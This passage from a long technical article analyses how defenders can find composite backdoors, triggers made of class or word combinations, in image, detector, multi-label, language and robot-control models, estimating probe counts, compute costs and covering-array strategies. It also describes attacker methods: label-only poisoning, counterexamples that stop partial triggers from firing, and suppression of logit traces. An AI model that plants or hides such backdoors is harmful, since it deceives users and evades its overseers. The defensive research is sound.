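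An example with invented measurements shows how the two rules differ. A person stands in the middle of a picture 640 pixels wide and 480 tall. The box around the person is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, and its top edge is 150 pixels below the top of the picture. The box around the umbrella is 180 pixels wide and 120 tall, so the person's box has about 1.4 times its area and satisfies the area condition.

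| Position of the umbrella | Overlap | Rule of Lin and colleagues | Rule of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred overhead, covering the top 40 pixels of the person's box | 0.084 | Met | Met |
| Centred overhead, covering the top 20 pixels | 0.040 | Not met | Met |
| 50 pixels right of centre, reaching 40 pixels below the person's top edge | 0.075 | Met | Not met |
| On the ground beside the person | 0 | Not met | Not met |

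Suppose the defender pastes this umbrella at a random position within the picture. Only about 2% of the possible positions satisfy all four of Lin and colleagues' conditions, so nearly all the probes would be wasted. Varying the umbrella's size as well could reduce the share further. A mixer that keeps the two objects apart would never satisfy the conditions, because they require an overlap. In practice the limits are probably less sharp, since the attacker uses the conditions to choose training images and the model learns only an approximation of them.

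Other rules are looser, so random pasting would satisfy them more often. Lin and colleagues required only an overlap above 0.017 for a cake and a knife to be labelled a bowl. For a keyboard and a mouse to be labelled a toaster, the distance between their centres had to be less than the keyboard's width plus its height.

Zhao and colleagues filmed nine videos to test whether a trigger of this kind works outside the dataset. In six, the person stayed under the umbrella while the lighting, viewing angle and distance (1 to 17 metres) varied, and the attack succeeded in more than 98% of cases. In the other three, the person and umbrella moved in and out of the required arrangement, and success remained above 95%. The backdoor therefore depends on how the person and umbrella are positioned and on almost nothing else, which makes it harder to find with a mixer that varies appearance more than arrangement.

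### Models that return several labels

Object detectors also make results harder to record. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that defences for image classifiers implicitly assume one label per image, which does not hold for detectors. The sampling defence makes this assumption when it records a single answer for each probe. With a detector, the defender has to compare all the reported objects with those actually in the picture.

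The same is true of multi-label classifiers, which list every class they find in an image without locating it. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) attacked such models using a combination of labels as the trigger. The attacker works for a company that annotates training images, and can change the labels but not the images. The attacker picks a combination that occurs in a suitable share of the images and falsifies only those images' labels. In the main experiment on COCO, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light together, which occurred in about 1.5% of the training images. The attacker deleted the traffic light from the labels of those images.

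The resulting models omitted the traffic light in 89.1% or 96.1% of triggered images, depending on the architecture. Chen and colleagues counted only images that a clean model had labelled correctly. Mean average precision over all classes fell only slightly, from 90.0 to 89.5 in one architecture and from 82.6 to 82.3 in the other. The attack can also make a model detect an absent object, such as a truck, or mistake one object for another.

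A table that records only unexpected third classes would show the added truck but not the missing traffic light, which is itself part of the trigger. To find the missing light, the defender needs a second table that records how often the model misses an object when certain other objects are present, compared with how often it misses that object when they are absent.

This test needs no mixer, because real photographs already contain the combination. In a validation set of 5,000 images with the same share of triggers, about 75 would show a person, a car and a traffic light. A clean model of the first architecture misses the traffic light in 9.6% of such images, or about seven. The backdoored model would miss it in at least 60. An average over 80 classes hides this difference, but a table of missed objects would make it obvious. The defender needs correct labels, though, and would have to get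 them from someone other than the company that annotated the training set.

Chen and colleagues did not try such a table, but one of the seven existing defences they tested, STRIP, also mixes images. It superimposes clean pictures on a suspicious input and checks whether the model's answers change. With 50 pictures laid over a triggered photograph, the person and the car usually remained recognisable, and the missing traffic light did not stand out. STRIP failed because the overlay preserved the trigger. That persistence could help a defender trying to produce combinations, although an overlay also brings in whatever else the second picture contains.

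*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) objects that attackers cannot activate a label-combination backdoor at will, because it requires images that naturally contain the combination. It also describes such triggers as unsuitable for models that return one label. The first objection seems too strong. In an additional test, Chen and colleagues let the attacker add images and pasted a television, scaled to a ninth of the picture's size, into the top left corner of car pictures. The backdoor succeeded on 91.8% of test images. But they made the training and test images in the same way, so a defender cannot infer from the result whether a television elsewhere in the picture would work.

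Later work also tries to repair models affected by these attacks. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes weakening the attacks by using differences in how the model's weights converge, which doesn't require choosing what to mix.

### Ways to cover more kinds of combination

The most direct remedy is to use several mixers. The defender should keep a separate table for each, because pooling the results dilutes the signal. If one of four mixers matches, a pooled table has r = 0.25 and the rule intensity drops from 3.2 to 0.8, while the matching mixer's own table still gives 3.2. Using several mixers multiplies the number of probes, and taking the highest score from several tables makes a clean model more likely to exceed the threshold. Lin and colleagues compared two mixers in an actual detection test, but they did not combine mixers or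 try to identify an unknown one.

Mixed samples might help a defender identify the attacker's mixer. The attacker trains the model on thousands of same-class mixtures, so the model should recognise two joined halves of different cats unusually well when the defender uses the same mixer. A defender could compare this accuracy across mixers and concentrate on the one with the highest accuracy. Lin and colleagues did not test this idea in their paper, and a model would show the same pattern if an honest developer had trained it on mixed images for other reasons.

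Natural photographs have no seams and show objects in realistic positions. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) find them in large collections by building a graph in which each class is a point and each line between two points records how many images contain both classes. They applied this method to ImageNet and Open Images, two widely used image collections, to find objects that could serve as triggers and to train backdoored models for research. Wenger and colleagues built the graph to study attacks, but a defender could also use it to collect test images for each pair of classes.

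Testing with real photographs works best against attacks that also depend on real photographs. Zhao and colleagues report that their attack works only if more than 0.9% of the training images satisfy the rule. A validation set of 5,000 images from the same source would then contain about 45 or more triggered images, already in the right arrangement. An attacker who makes combinations artificially doesn't need this minimum and can choose a pair of classes that almost never appear together. The method also can't be used on CIFAR-10, because each image shows only one object.

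A generative model could fill some of these gaps by producing pictures of rare pairs in many arrangements, without a visible seam. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, to produce training images of a physical trigger under varied conditions. This is evidence that generated images can plant a backdoor, but it doesn't show that they can find an unknown one. A tester would also have to check that each picture contains both objects in the intended positions. Face recognition would be harder still, because the generator would have to reproduce the particular people the model is trained to recognize.

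## What it costs to cover every pair of classes

Even with the right mixer, a defender has to test the right pair of classes, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so CIFAR-10 has 45, the traffic-sign task with 43 classes has 903, and the face-recognition task with 1,283 people has 822,403.

Lin and colleagues could not complete their defence on the face model. They report that it needed more than 11 hours, but don't give the hardware or the number of mixtures. For comparison, training the backdoored face model took them 13.2 hours. Neural Cleanse, a scanner that searches for a small trigger patch for each class in turn, had not finished the same task after four days.

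### How many random mixtures the averaged charts need

The GPF charts need enough probes to distinguish the backdoor's effect from chance variation. The following estimate uses the same assumptions as the earlier worked example. Classes are drawn at random with equal probability, a clean model splits its answers evenly between the two classes in the picture, and the backdoor affects only mixtures of its trigger labels, A and B. The backdoor succeeds on a fraction s of those mixtures.

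Every probe has two sources, so after N probes the chart of class A contains about 2N/K results. The target label C is the partner in one of every K of these and wins a share c of those mixtures (here c = 0.5), so its background frequency is c/K. The backdoor adds s/K. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a measured frequency, is about

√[(c/K) / (2N/K)] = √(c / 2N)

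For the expected excess to be more than z standard errors, s/K must be larger than z√(c / 2N), which gives

N > z²cK² / (2s²)

The standard error does not depend on the number of classes, K, but the excess shrinks as 1/K, so the number of mixtures needed grows as K². With z = 3, CIFAR-10 needs about 345 mixtures (s = 0.808) and the face task needs about 5 million (s = 0.863).

Only about six of those 5 million mixtures combine the two trigger people. The model classifies about five of the six as C, and person A's chart adds these to about three C results from pictures that really contain C. The averaged charts therefore need millions of probes to reveal an effect that occurs in about six of them. A pair table would give those six results their own entry.

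The estimate is optimistic in several ways. At this N, the measured excess falls below three standard errors about half the time by chance, so reliable detection takes more probes. Some faces are also easier to recognise than others, and no number of probes will average out the resulting differences between classes. If the defender's mixer produces suitable combinations only a quarter of the time, s falls to a quarter of its value and N rises sixteenfold, to about 80 million for the face task.

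### Why many classes call for a stricter threshold

A threshold of three standard errors suits a single comparison, because chance alone exceeds it only about once in 740 comparisons. But the defender doesn't know the trigger or the target, so they have to consider every pair of classes with every possible third class. There are 360 such triples for CIFAR-10 and about 1.05 billion for the face task.

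Suppose a triple counts as suspicious only if C has an excess of at least three standard errors in the charts of both A and B. If the two charts vary independently, about one in 550,000 triples from a clean model will be flagged by chance. The expected number of false findings is then below 0.001 for CIFAR-10, but about 1,900 for the face task.

Reducing that number to 0.01 requires a z of about 4.5, which raises the face task's requirement to about 11 million mixtures. Even this is too low, because the calculation uses a normal distribution for chance variation, which underestimates how often counts this small far exceed their average. The Poisson distribution, which describes small counts better, gives about 18 million.

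### Testing each pair directly

A defender can avoid most of this work by going through a list of all the pairs instead of drawing them at random. A simple rule would be to probe each pair three times and flag it if at least two probes produce the same third class. The chance of catching a backdoor with success rate s is then 3s²(1 − s) + s³, if the probes are independent and use the right mixer. This is 90% for the CIFAR-10 backdoor and 95% for the one in the face model.

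| Task | Classes | Pairs | Random mixtures for the averaged charts (z = 3) | Three probes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 45 | 345 | 135 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 903 | 5,700 | 2,709 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 822,403 | 5.0 million | 2.5 million |

Direct testing needs about half as many probes as the charts do at z = 3, and about a seventh of the 18 million they need at the stricter threshold. The advantage is smaller if clean models often produce third classes, because many harmless pairs will then need a closer look.

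Working from a list also guarantees that the defender tests every pair. With 822,403 random mixtures of faces instead, the defender would test each pair once on average but miss about 37% of the pairs.

A weak backdoor is harder to catch this way. For the weakest of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, whose backdoor succeeds 22.5% of the time, three probes would flag the trigger pair only 13% of the time. With only 10 classes, the defender can use more probes per pair, since 100 for each of the 45 pairs is only 4,500 in total.

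### From probes to hours

The face model has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, the same layout as VGG-16, a large and rather slow image classifier. A low estimate of its speed is about 220 images per second, scaled from the speed of another common network, ResNet-50, on the Nvidia T4, a graphics card released in 2018. The T4 runs ResNet-50 at about 850 images per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and VGG-16 needs nearly four times as much arithmetic per image.

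On a much faster card, preparing the images could become the bottleneck. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) measured how fast software can supply images to a graphics card. With the TorchVision library, the median rate ranged from 22 to about 4,550 images per second, depending on the processing steps. Each probe needs two source images, so the highest rate would allow about 2,275 probes per second if mixing took no extra time and the card could keep up.

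| Plan for the face model | Probes | At 220 probes per second | At 2,275 probes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe per pair | 0.8 million | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Three probes per pair | 2.5 million | 3.1 hours | 18 minutes |
| Random mixtures, z = 3 | 5.0 million | 6.3 hours | 36 minutes |
| Random mixtures, stricter threshold | 18 million | 23 hours | 2.2 hours |

The defender can also load the pictures into memory once instead of rereading the files for each probe. Twenty face pictures for each of the 1,283 people take up about 3.9 gigabytes uncompressed, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Making each probe then only requires cropping one face and pasting it into another picture.

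The obstacle Lin and colleagues met in 2020 therefore no longer rules out testing a model of this size. Someone with a single older graphics card could test every pair in an afternoon. In the original attempt, 5 million probes in 11 hours would be only about 126 per second. The way it prepared the images may have slowed it down, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check this.

This approach is still impractical for models with far more classes. A face-recognition system with 100,000 identities has about 5 billion pairs, and probing each pair once would take 25 days even at the faster rate. Trying four mixers would take 100 days. A defender who can only query a model on someone else's server may also face query limits or a charge per query.

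### Retesting only the suspicious pairs

A defender can use fewer probes by testing each pair once and retesting only the pairs that produce a third class. Suppose a clean face model gives a third class for 10% of mixtures (an invented figure). The first pass takes 822,403 probes and leaves about 82,000 pairs to retest. Testing each of these four more times brings the total to about 1.15 million probes, less than half the number needed to test every pair three times.

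The saving depends on how often harmless mixtures produce a third class. If half of them did, the total would rise to 2.5 million and the advantage over three probes per pair would disappear.

The first pass also limits what the defence can find, because retesting other pairs cannot recover a trigger pair that it missed. In the face model, the single probe of the trigger pair fails 14% of the time. With a success rate of 22.5%, the first pass would miss the pair more than three-quarters of the time. Probing each pair twice in the first pass would reduce the 14% to about 2% but, under the same 10% assumption, would bring the total to about 2.3 million probes.

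The procedure that Lin and colleagues tested on composite backdoors has no retesting stage. Adding one would be easy, and it could use new source images and different positions so that a single odd photograph would not be enough to flag a harmless pair.

### Letting earlier results guide the search

A defender can keep deciding which pair to test next instead of making one cut after the first pass. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler should favour the machines that have paid out well but sometimes try the others.

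Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, applied this idea to trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that pushes many inputs into one class. Some backdoors affect only images of one class, so the method treats each combination of an affected class and a target class as a separate option, or arm. It first runs two rounds of optimisation on every arm. In each later round, it picks the most promising arm with 70% probability and a random one otherwise. An arm looks promising if its trigger is already small or has been shrinking quickly.

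Shen and colleagues found that early rankings of possible target labels can be misleading. For 100 backdoored models from each of four collections, they ranked the labels by the size of the trigger found for each. The true target ranked first in only 60–70% of the models after the initial rounds, but this rose to about 90% as the search continued. An older shortcut, which permanently drops the less promising labels after a few steps, correctly classified only 58% of models on average as clean or backdoored. In one of the four collections, the bandit method took about 33 minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse took more than eight hours.

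The sampling defence would probably gain less from a bandit. Shen and colleagues point out that when there are many arms, the initial rounds account for most of the computation. For the face model, probing every pair once takes 822,403 probes, and a bandit can only reduce the testing that follows.

The feedback is also less useful. A shrinking trigger shows that the search is making progress, but when a mixture of two faces is classified as one of those two people, the result doesn't indicate whether the next mixture might be classified as a third person. If the first probe of the trigger pair fails, the pair looks like any harmless one and is tested again only if it is picked at random. With 30% of later probes chosen at random, the pair has only about a 31% chance of a second test in the next million probes.

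Shen and colleagues explicitly exclude composite attacks from their work, so their results support the scheduling idea but not its use on composite backdoors.

### Checking only the classes that matter

A defender might care about only a few target labels, such as the people whose faces open a secure door. Trigger inversion then needs far fewer searches, because it runs a separate search for each target. The sampling defence still needs most of its initial probes, because one mixture of persons A and B tests for every possible target at once. With a single sensitive target, 821,121 of the 822,403 pairs still need testing, since only the pairs that include the target can be skipped.

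Checking only for backdoors that lead to the sensitive target mainly reduces retesting. If third-class answers are spread evenly over the other people, only about 64 of the 82,000 suspicious pairs in the earlier example will have produced that target. But the defender misses every backdoor that leads to someone else, including an ordinary employee who can open the same door.

Limiting the trigger labels reduces the work far more. If only 50 of the people the model recognizes could plausibly stand in front of the camera, they form just 1,225 pairs. But an attacker who can hold up photographs or submit edited files is not limited to those 50.

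A tester may also be able to find suspicious classes from the model's logits. Shen and colleagues screen the possible targets before their search by checking which labels receive fairly high logits on clean images of other classes. To look for backdoors that affect all classes, they keep a label if its logit is among the top 25% for at least 65% of the clean images. This cut 1,000 possible targets to 20 in models trained on ImageNet without reducing detection accuracy.

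That version would probably discard the target of a composite backdoor, because nothing should raise the target's score on images of unrelated classes. Another version from Shen and colleagues examines each source class separately and requires a candidate target to rank high on 90% of that class's images. In the invented logits of the first section, the backdoor raised the bird score on ordinary airplane and automobile pictures, so this version could show that bird ranks high for both classes. The defender would then mix only classes for which the same third class ranks high.

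However, real composite backdoors may not leave this trace, because most of the attack's success seems to come from rearranging the features rather than raising one score. An attacker could also suppress the trace deliberately. Shen and colleagues tried this with patch-style backdoors on CIFAR-10, penalising high logits for the target class on clean images during training. A moderate penalty reduced their detection accuracy from 100% to 70%, but it also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4%, which a customer would probably notice.

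### Putting several classes in one image

A picture with three faces contains three pairs of people, and one with four contains six. A defender would need at least 274,000 pictures with three faces, or 137,000 with four, to cover every pair in the face model. The network takes the same time to process a picture regardless of how many faces it contains.

In Lin and colleagues' trigger+other tests, a third person in the picture lowered the backdoor's success rate by only about five percentage points, which is some evidence that testing three classes per picture would work. The defender would lose about that much sensitivity per picture but need two thirds fewer probes.

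That result comes from one arrangement, with the unrelated face in front and both trigger people behind it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will often put one of the trigger people in front, and Lin and colleagues don't report how well the backdoor works in that case. A fourth face would leave less room for each person and could weaken the trigger further. The approach also doesn't suit the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures or backdoors that depend on an exact arrangement of two objects.

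A suspicious result from a three-face picture does not show which pair caused it, so the defender has to test all three pairs in the picture separately. A clean model may also make more errors on crowded pictures, which would lead to more of these follow-up tests and reduce the saving.

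## Triggers with three or more parts

A backdoor can require more than two classes to appear together. For example, a face-recognition model might output person C only when persons A, B and D are all in the picture. The order of a trigger is the number of parts that must be present. Testing every pair of classes will reveal an order-three trigger only if two of its parts sometimes activate the backdoor.

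### What each extra class costs the attacker and the defender

On the face-recognition task, Lin and colleagues trained backdoored models with two, three and four trigger labels and tested them on 500 images. The attack's success rate was 2.7 percentage points lower with four labels than with two. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2.3 points in samples of this size, so the result is only weak evidence that adding labels weakens the attack.

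The defender's computing time rises much faster. The last two columns of the table use the two speeds from the previous section, with the faster card's speed adjusted because a triple needs three source images and a quadruple needs four.

| Trigger labels | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary faces | Combinations of 1,283 people | One probe each, older card | One probe each, faster card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
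| 2 | 86.3% | 99.7% | 822,403 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 85.0% | 99.7% | 351 million | 18 days | 2.7 days |
| 4 | 83.6% | 99.6% | 112 billion | 16 years | 3.1 years |

Lin and colleagues write that the complexity of detecting combinations beyond pairs "grows exponentially", which needs some correction. The number of ways to choose t classes from K is

K(K − 1) … (K − t + 1) / t!

or roughly Kᵗ / t! when K is much larger than t. For a fixed order t, this is a polynomial in the number of classes. Doubling the number of classes multiplies the pairs by about four, the triples by eight and the quadruples by sixteen. The steep growth comes from raising the order. In the face model, there are 427 times as many triples as pairs, and 320 times as many quadruples as triples. The count is exponential in the number of classes only if the defender wants to test combinations of every size, because K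 classes have 2ᴷ subsets.

A model with few classes has few combinations to test. CIFAR-10 has only 120 triples and 210 quadruples, which a defender could probe in seconds. But its images are so small that three objects side by side would each get a strip about 11 pixels wide, and the model might not recognise any of them.

The success rates also don't reflect how hard the trigger is to present. Unless attackers can submit an edited file, they have to get three or four particular people in front of a camera at once. Attackers who rely on natural photographs may also not find enough training images that contain every part of the trigger. Lin and colleagues report an average of 7.7 objects per picture in COCO but only 2.3 in VOC, which means many VOC pictures have too few objects to contain a three-object trigger.

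### Whether part of the trigger is enough

The defender can avoid searching all the triples if part of the trigger also activates the backdoor. Suppose any two of the three trigger people produce the target class in half of the probes. The previous section's rule flags a pair when at least two of its three probes produce the same third class. This rule would flag each of the three pairs inside the trigger with 50% probability, and at least one of them with 87.5% probability.

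Once the defender has found A and B, they can add each of the other 1,281 people in turn and see who raises the target's share. With three probes per person, this takes 3,843 more probes. The whole search takes about 2.5 million probes, plus a few thousand for each harmless pair that the rule also flags. Probing every triple once would take 351 million.

The search becomes less reliable as partial triggers fire less often. If they fire 30% of the time, the three-probe rule catches at least one of the pairs in 52% of cases. If they fire 10% of the time, it does so in only 8% of cases. Using twenty probes per pair would raise that 8% to 94%, but it would take 16 million probes in total, and the same rule would flag many more harmless pairs. If partial triggers never fire, testing pairs does not help the defender find the full trigger.

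Lin and colleagues do not report how their three- and four-label models respond to incomplete combinations. Their training method gives some reason to expect that an incomplete combination would activate the backdoor. In a three-label attack, every poisonous sample contains all three trigger people (A, B and D), and mixed samples contain only one person. No training image shows A with B but without D, so the model can reduce its training error just as well by learning to output C whenever A and B appear together.

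Experiments on language models show that this kind of shortcut occurs. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used prompts with two components, an instruction and the text to apply it to. Their trigger was one ordinary word in each component. In one task, the model had to choose which of six emotions a short message expressed, and the backdoor made it answer "joy".

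The experiment compared three ways of training the language model LLaMA-7B, which differed in the counterexamples they included. A counterexample is a prompt with an incomplete or misplaced trigger, paired with the correct answer. The table shows how often each arrangement of the trigger words produced the attacker's answer.

| Counterexamples in training | Each word in its place | Instruction word alone | Input word alone | Both words in the instruction | Both words in the input |
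|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Single words | 100% | 2% | 3% | 44% | 23% |
| Single words and misplaced pairs | 100% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

Without counterexamples, the model learned the input word as the whole trigger and ignored the instruction word. A defender who tested words one at a time could have found this supposedly two-part backdoor. Counterexamples with single words removed that weakness, but the backdoor still often activated when both words were in the same part of the prompt, so Huang and colleagues also had to add counterexamples for misplaced pairs.

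With a smaller share of poisoned data but the full set of counterexamples, the same model reached 100% attack success. False-triggering rates were at most 2.06% across seven incomplete or misplaced arrangements of the trigger. A model without a backdoor wrongly answered "joy" in 2.2% to 3.0% of the same tests, so a defender who tested only partial triggers would have seen only ordinary errors.

Part of the trigger sometimes worked on its own. When Huang and colleagues poisoned very little of the training data for a larger model, LLaMA-30B, the model gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time with the complete trigger and 39% with the input word alone. In models that also accept images, the text part alone sometimes activated the backdoor in more than 60% of tests, while the image part alone almost never did. A defender therefore has a chance of finding a partial trigger when the attacker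 had little data or trained the model carelessly.

A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete versions, which is 2 for two parts, 6 for three and 14 for four. In a composite backdoor, the normal samples already teach the model to recognise each class alone, so the attacker needs counterexamples only for the three pairs in a three-label trigger, or the six pairs and four triples in a four-label one. In the four-label case, the attacker knows these ten combinations, but the defender has to search among 112 billion sets of four labels.

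Huang and colleagues found that adding counterexamples could slightly lower the attack's success rate, and they expect that preventing every false activation would be hard if a prompt had too many components. They also tested triggers of three and four words spread over the two components. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100%, but they don't report false activation rates for these longer triggers.

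### Recent backdoors that need several conditions

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tested a three-part trigger more directly. They used a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot using camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. Their backdoor requires one condition in each of these three channels. With all three present, the model produced the attacker's action in 71% of tests on one dataset and 63% on another. None of the six incomplete combinations produced it.

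Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that a defender who has found two of the three parts will always see normal behaviour, which slightly overstates their evidence. They ran each test on 100 recorded frames, and zero activations in 100 are compatible with a true activation rate of up to about 3%. The image-only test also used just half of the visual pattern. In a related two-part attack, an undivided pattern activated the backdoor on its own in 12% of tests.

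The two-part attack also shows that an attacker may not succeed in making every part of the trigger necessary. On one dataset, the attack worked as intended, firing in 79% of tests with the complete trigger and in none with a part missing. On the other, it fired in 43% of tests with the complete trigger and in 46% with an incomplete one. A search through single conditions would therefore have found it.

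The three-part attack worked less well on a larger model, succeeding in 24% to 50% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. Syeda and Elmahallawy have not yet tested a trained backdoor on a physical robot; their demonstration with a real arm used scripted movements.

Their backdoor is also harder to test for because a certain marker in the instruction keeps the robot's behaviour normal even when the other two conditions are present. A probe therefore has to contain every required part and leave out anything that turns the backdoor off.

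Several recent attacks on language models combine the wording of a prompt with another condition, such as input length or the number of turns in the conversation. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that needs both a cue in the text and a minimum input length, with counterexamples that contain only one of the two. The cue can dominate the weaker length signal during training, much as one word came to activate the backdoor by itself in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the backdoor depends on how many turns a conversation has had, and the attacker can also require certain content.

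Conditions can also concern meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test model that expresses slanted views only when a user asks about policy and also mentions having a federal role. Either condition alone leads to unremarkable answers. (The paper's detector, which examines the model's internal activity, belongs with the methods that do not enumerate combinations.)

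Adding parts to a trigger also makes accidental discovery less likely. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers made of one to five words on models that can use software tools. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every configuration, and longer combinations worked better. On 5,000 ordinary queries, one-word triggers caused false activations about 1% of the time, two-word triggers 0.2% to 0.3%, and five-word triggers 0.1%. Even 0.1% is about five false activations in 5,000 queries, so a tester who logged every tool call might still notice them.

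A partial trigger may have a different effect from the complete one. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that progresses in stages as different trigger terms accumulate over a conversation. The model first omits necessary reasoning steps, then makes reasoning errors but still gives the right answer, and finally gives a wrong answer. A tester who recorded only final answers would miss the first two stages, but one who checked the reasoning could notice them and investigate further. However, a separate program counts the trigger terms, so testing the model without that program would not reproduce the progression.

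An attacker who can alter the network's structure may not need counterexamples. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes triggers whose logic is spread over several parts of a network, so that only a specific set of partial triggers activates the hidden path. Because the attacker builds this rule into the network's connections, the model does not have to learn it from examples. This could remove the accidental responses to partial triggers that a staged search relies on.

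### Testing many combinations at once

Software testers face a similar problem when a program fails only under a certain combination of settings. They often use a covering array, which IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines as a set of tests in which every t-way combination of values appears at least once. The number t, called the interaction strength, corresponds to the order of a backdoor's trigger.

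A small example uses pictures that may or may not contain a person, a dog and a car. There are eight possible pictures, but these four cover every pairwise combination:

| Picture | Person | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2 | Absent | Present | Present |
| 3 | Present | Absent | Present |
| 4 | Present | Present | Absent |

Any two of the three object columns contain all four combinations of absent and present. But no picture contains all three objects, so this array would miss an order-three trigger that needs a person, a dog and a car. To guarantee finding it, the tester needs an array of strength three, which in this small example means all eight pictures.

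The savings grow with the number of fields a tester can set independently. An example in LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* covers all three-way combinations of ten on/off fields in 13 tests, although the ten fields have 1,024 possible combinations. This is possible because each test sets all ten fields and so covers 120 three-way combinations.

According to NIST, the US standards institute, the number of tests that practical tools generate is proportional to

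vᵗ log n

where n is the number of fields, v is the number of values each can take and t is the interaction strength. Adding fields is cheap, since going from 10 fields to 100 only doubles the logarithm. Adding values is more expensive, because doubling v multiplies the tests for three-way coverage by eight. NIST calls this growth exponential in the number of values, but for a fixed t it is polynomial. As with the combinations of faces, the exponential growth is in t.

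Pictures usually cannot hold enough objects to get the full benefit of testing many combinations at once. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives an exact formula for pairs of on/off fields, by which ten tests are enough for up to 126 fields. In principle, ten pictures could cover all 3,160 pairs of COCO's 80 classes. But in the standard construction each class appears in half the tests, so each picture would contain 40 classes on average.

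A more realistic plan for COCO would put eight different objects in each picture, close to the dataset's average number of objects. Each picture would then contain 28 pairs and 56 triples. Covering all 82,160 triples would take at least 1,468 pictures, and somewhat more in practice because some triples will be repeated. This is still far fewer than the 82,160 pictures needed with three objects each.

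Faces take up more of the picture. With four faces in each picture, a defender would need at least 88 million pictures to cover every triple of classes in the face model. A CIFAR-10 probe that joins two half-images contains no triples, so a covering array can't reduce the number of probes needed there.

Prompts fit the method better, because a tester can change many aspects of a prompt independently. Suppose a tester defines six fields (for example the task, topic, language, length, turn number and available tools) with ten values each. This gives a million possible prompts but only 20,000 three-way combinations of values. Each prompt covers 20 of these combinations, so an array that covers them all needs at least 1,000 prompts.

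Random prompts also work quite well in this example. Each three-way combination appears in one in 1,000 random prompts on average, so 3,000 prompts would cover about 95% of the combinations. If a three-part backdoor fired in 63% of the prompts that contain its trigger, 5,000 random prompts would have about a 96% chance of activating it at least once.

A covering array guarantees only that each combination appears once, so it would miss the same backdoor 37% of the time. Running the array three times with different wording would reduce the miss rate to about 5%. When a prompt produces suspicious behaviour, the tester can change one field at a time. The changes that stop the behaviour identify the parts of the trigger. If the backdoor does not fire reliably, the tester will have to repeat each change several times.

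A covering array of strength three can miss a three-part trigger if a value in a fourth field suppresses the backdoor, because the trigger might appear only in prompts that also contain that value. An array of strength four would guarantee a prompt that combines the trigger with a different value in the fourth field, but with ten values per field it would need at least 10,000 prompts.

The tester also has to decide how many parts to combine at most. NIST has not seen a software failure that involved more than six factors, and most involve only one or two. But those faults were accidental, and an attacker can deliberately choose a trigger with seven parts. Adding parts also makes the attack harder, because a seven-part trigger has 126 incomplete versions that the attacker must keep from activating the backdoor, and all seven parts have to fit into one input.

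When full coverage is impractical, a defender can still measure how much a set of tests covers. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the t-way combinations. A tester could therefore report that the existing tests contain, say, all the pairs and 40% of the triples. This would be more informative than the number of tests alone, particularly for collections of natural photographs in which a few common combinations recur often.

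### Why open-ended text has no list of classes

A text classifier with fixed labels is not especially hard to test. The news model that Lin and colleagues attacked has four topics, which form six pairs and four triples. A defender could test all ten combinations many times, provided the trigger is a combination of topics.

Huang and colleagues' emotion task also has a short list of labels, but the trigger parts were words unrelated to the six emotions. Testing every combination of emotions, such as a sad message mixed with an angry one, would have activated the backdoor only by accident.

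A defender could try to replace the missing list with a list of words. 10,000 common words form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, and the number grows further if word order matters. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor trained to fire only when four words appear in an exact order. A list of 10,000 words allows about 10 quadrillion ordered sequences of four different words.

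The search may be easier in practice because a backdoored model can respond to more than the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that in the backdoored models it tested, other words also set off the harmful behaviour, and the position of the trigger made little difference. A defender might therefore find the backdoor by trying a word close enough to the trigger. But an attacker can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* were trained on prompts similar in meaning to the trigger but paired with ordinary answers.

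Even a complete dictionary would leave out many possible conditions. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and cites earlier work in which the trigger was fine-tuning the model (training it further) or a set of short strings scattered across a conversation. A tester who learns of such attacks can add a field for the speaker or the turn number. A covering array is then guaranteed to cover the values in that field, but not conditions the tester did not think to include.

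Open-ended answers are also harder to judge. A defender can record an error without looking at the picture when a classifier labels an image that is half airplane and half automobile as a bird. But if a language model writes three paragraphs about a policy question, someone has to decide whether the answer is slanted, and repeat that for each of a few thousand prompts.

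## False alarms from clean models

A clean model can also assign mixtures of two classes to a third. If it does this often enough for one pair, the result looks like a composite backdoor, and the defender may wrongly reject the model.

### Why a clean model may answer with a third class

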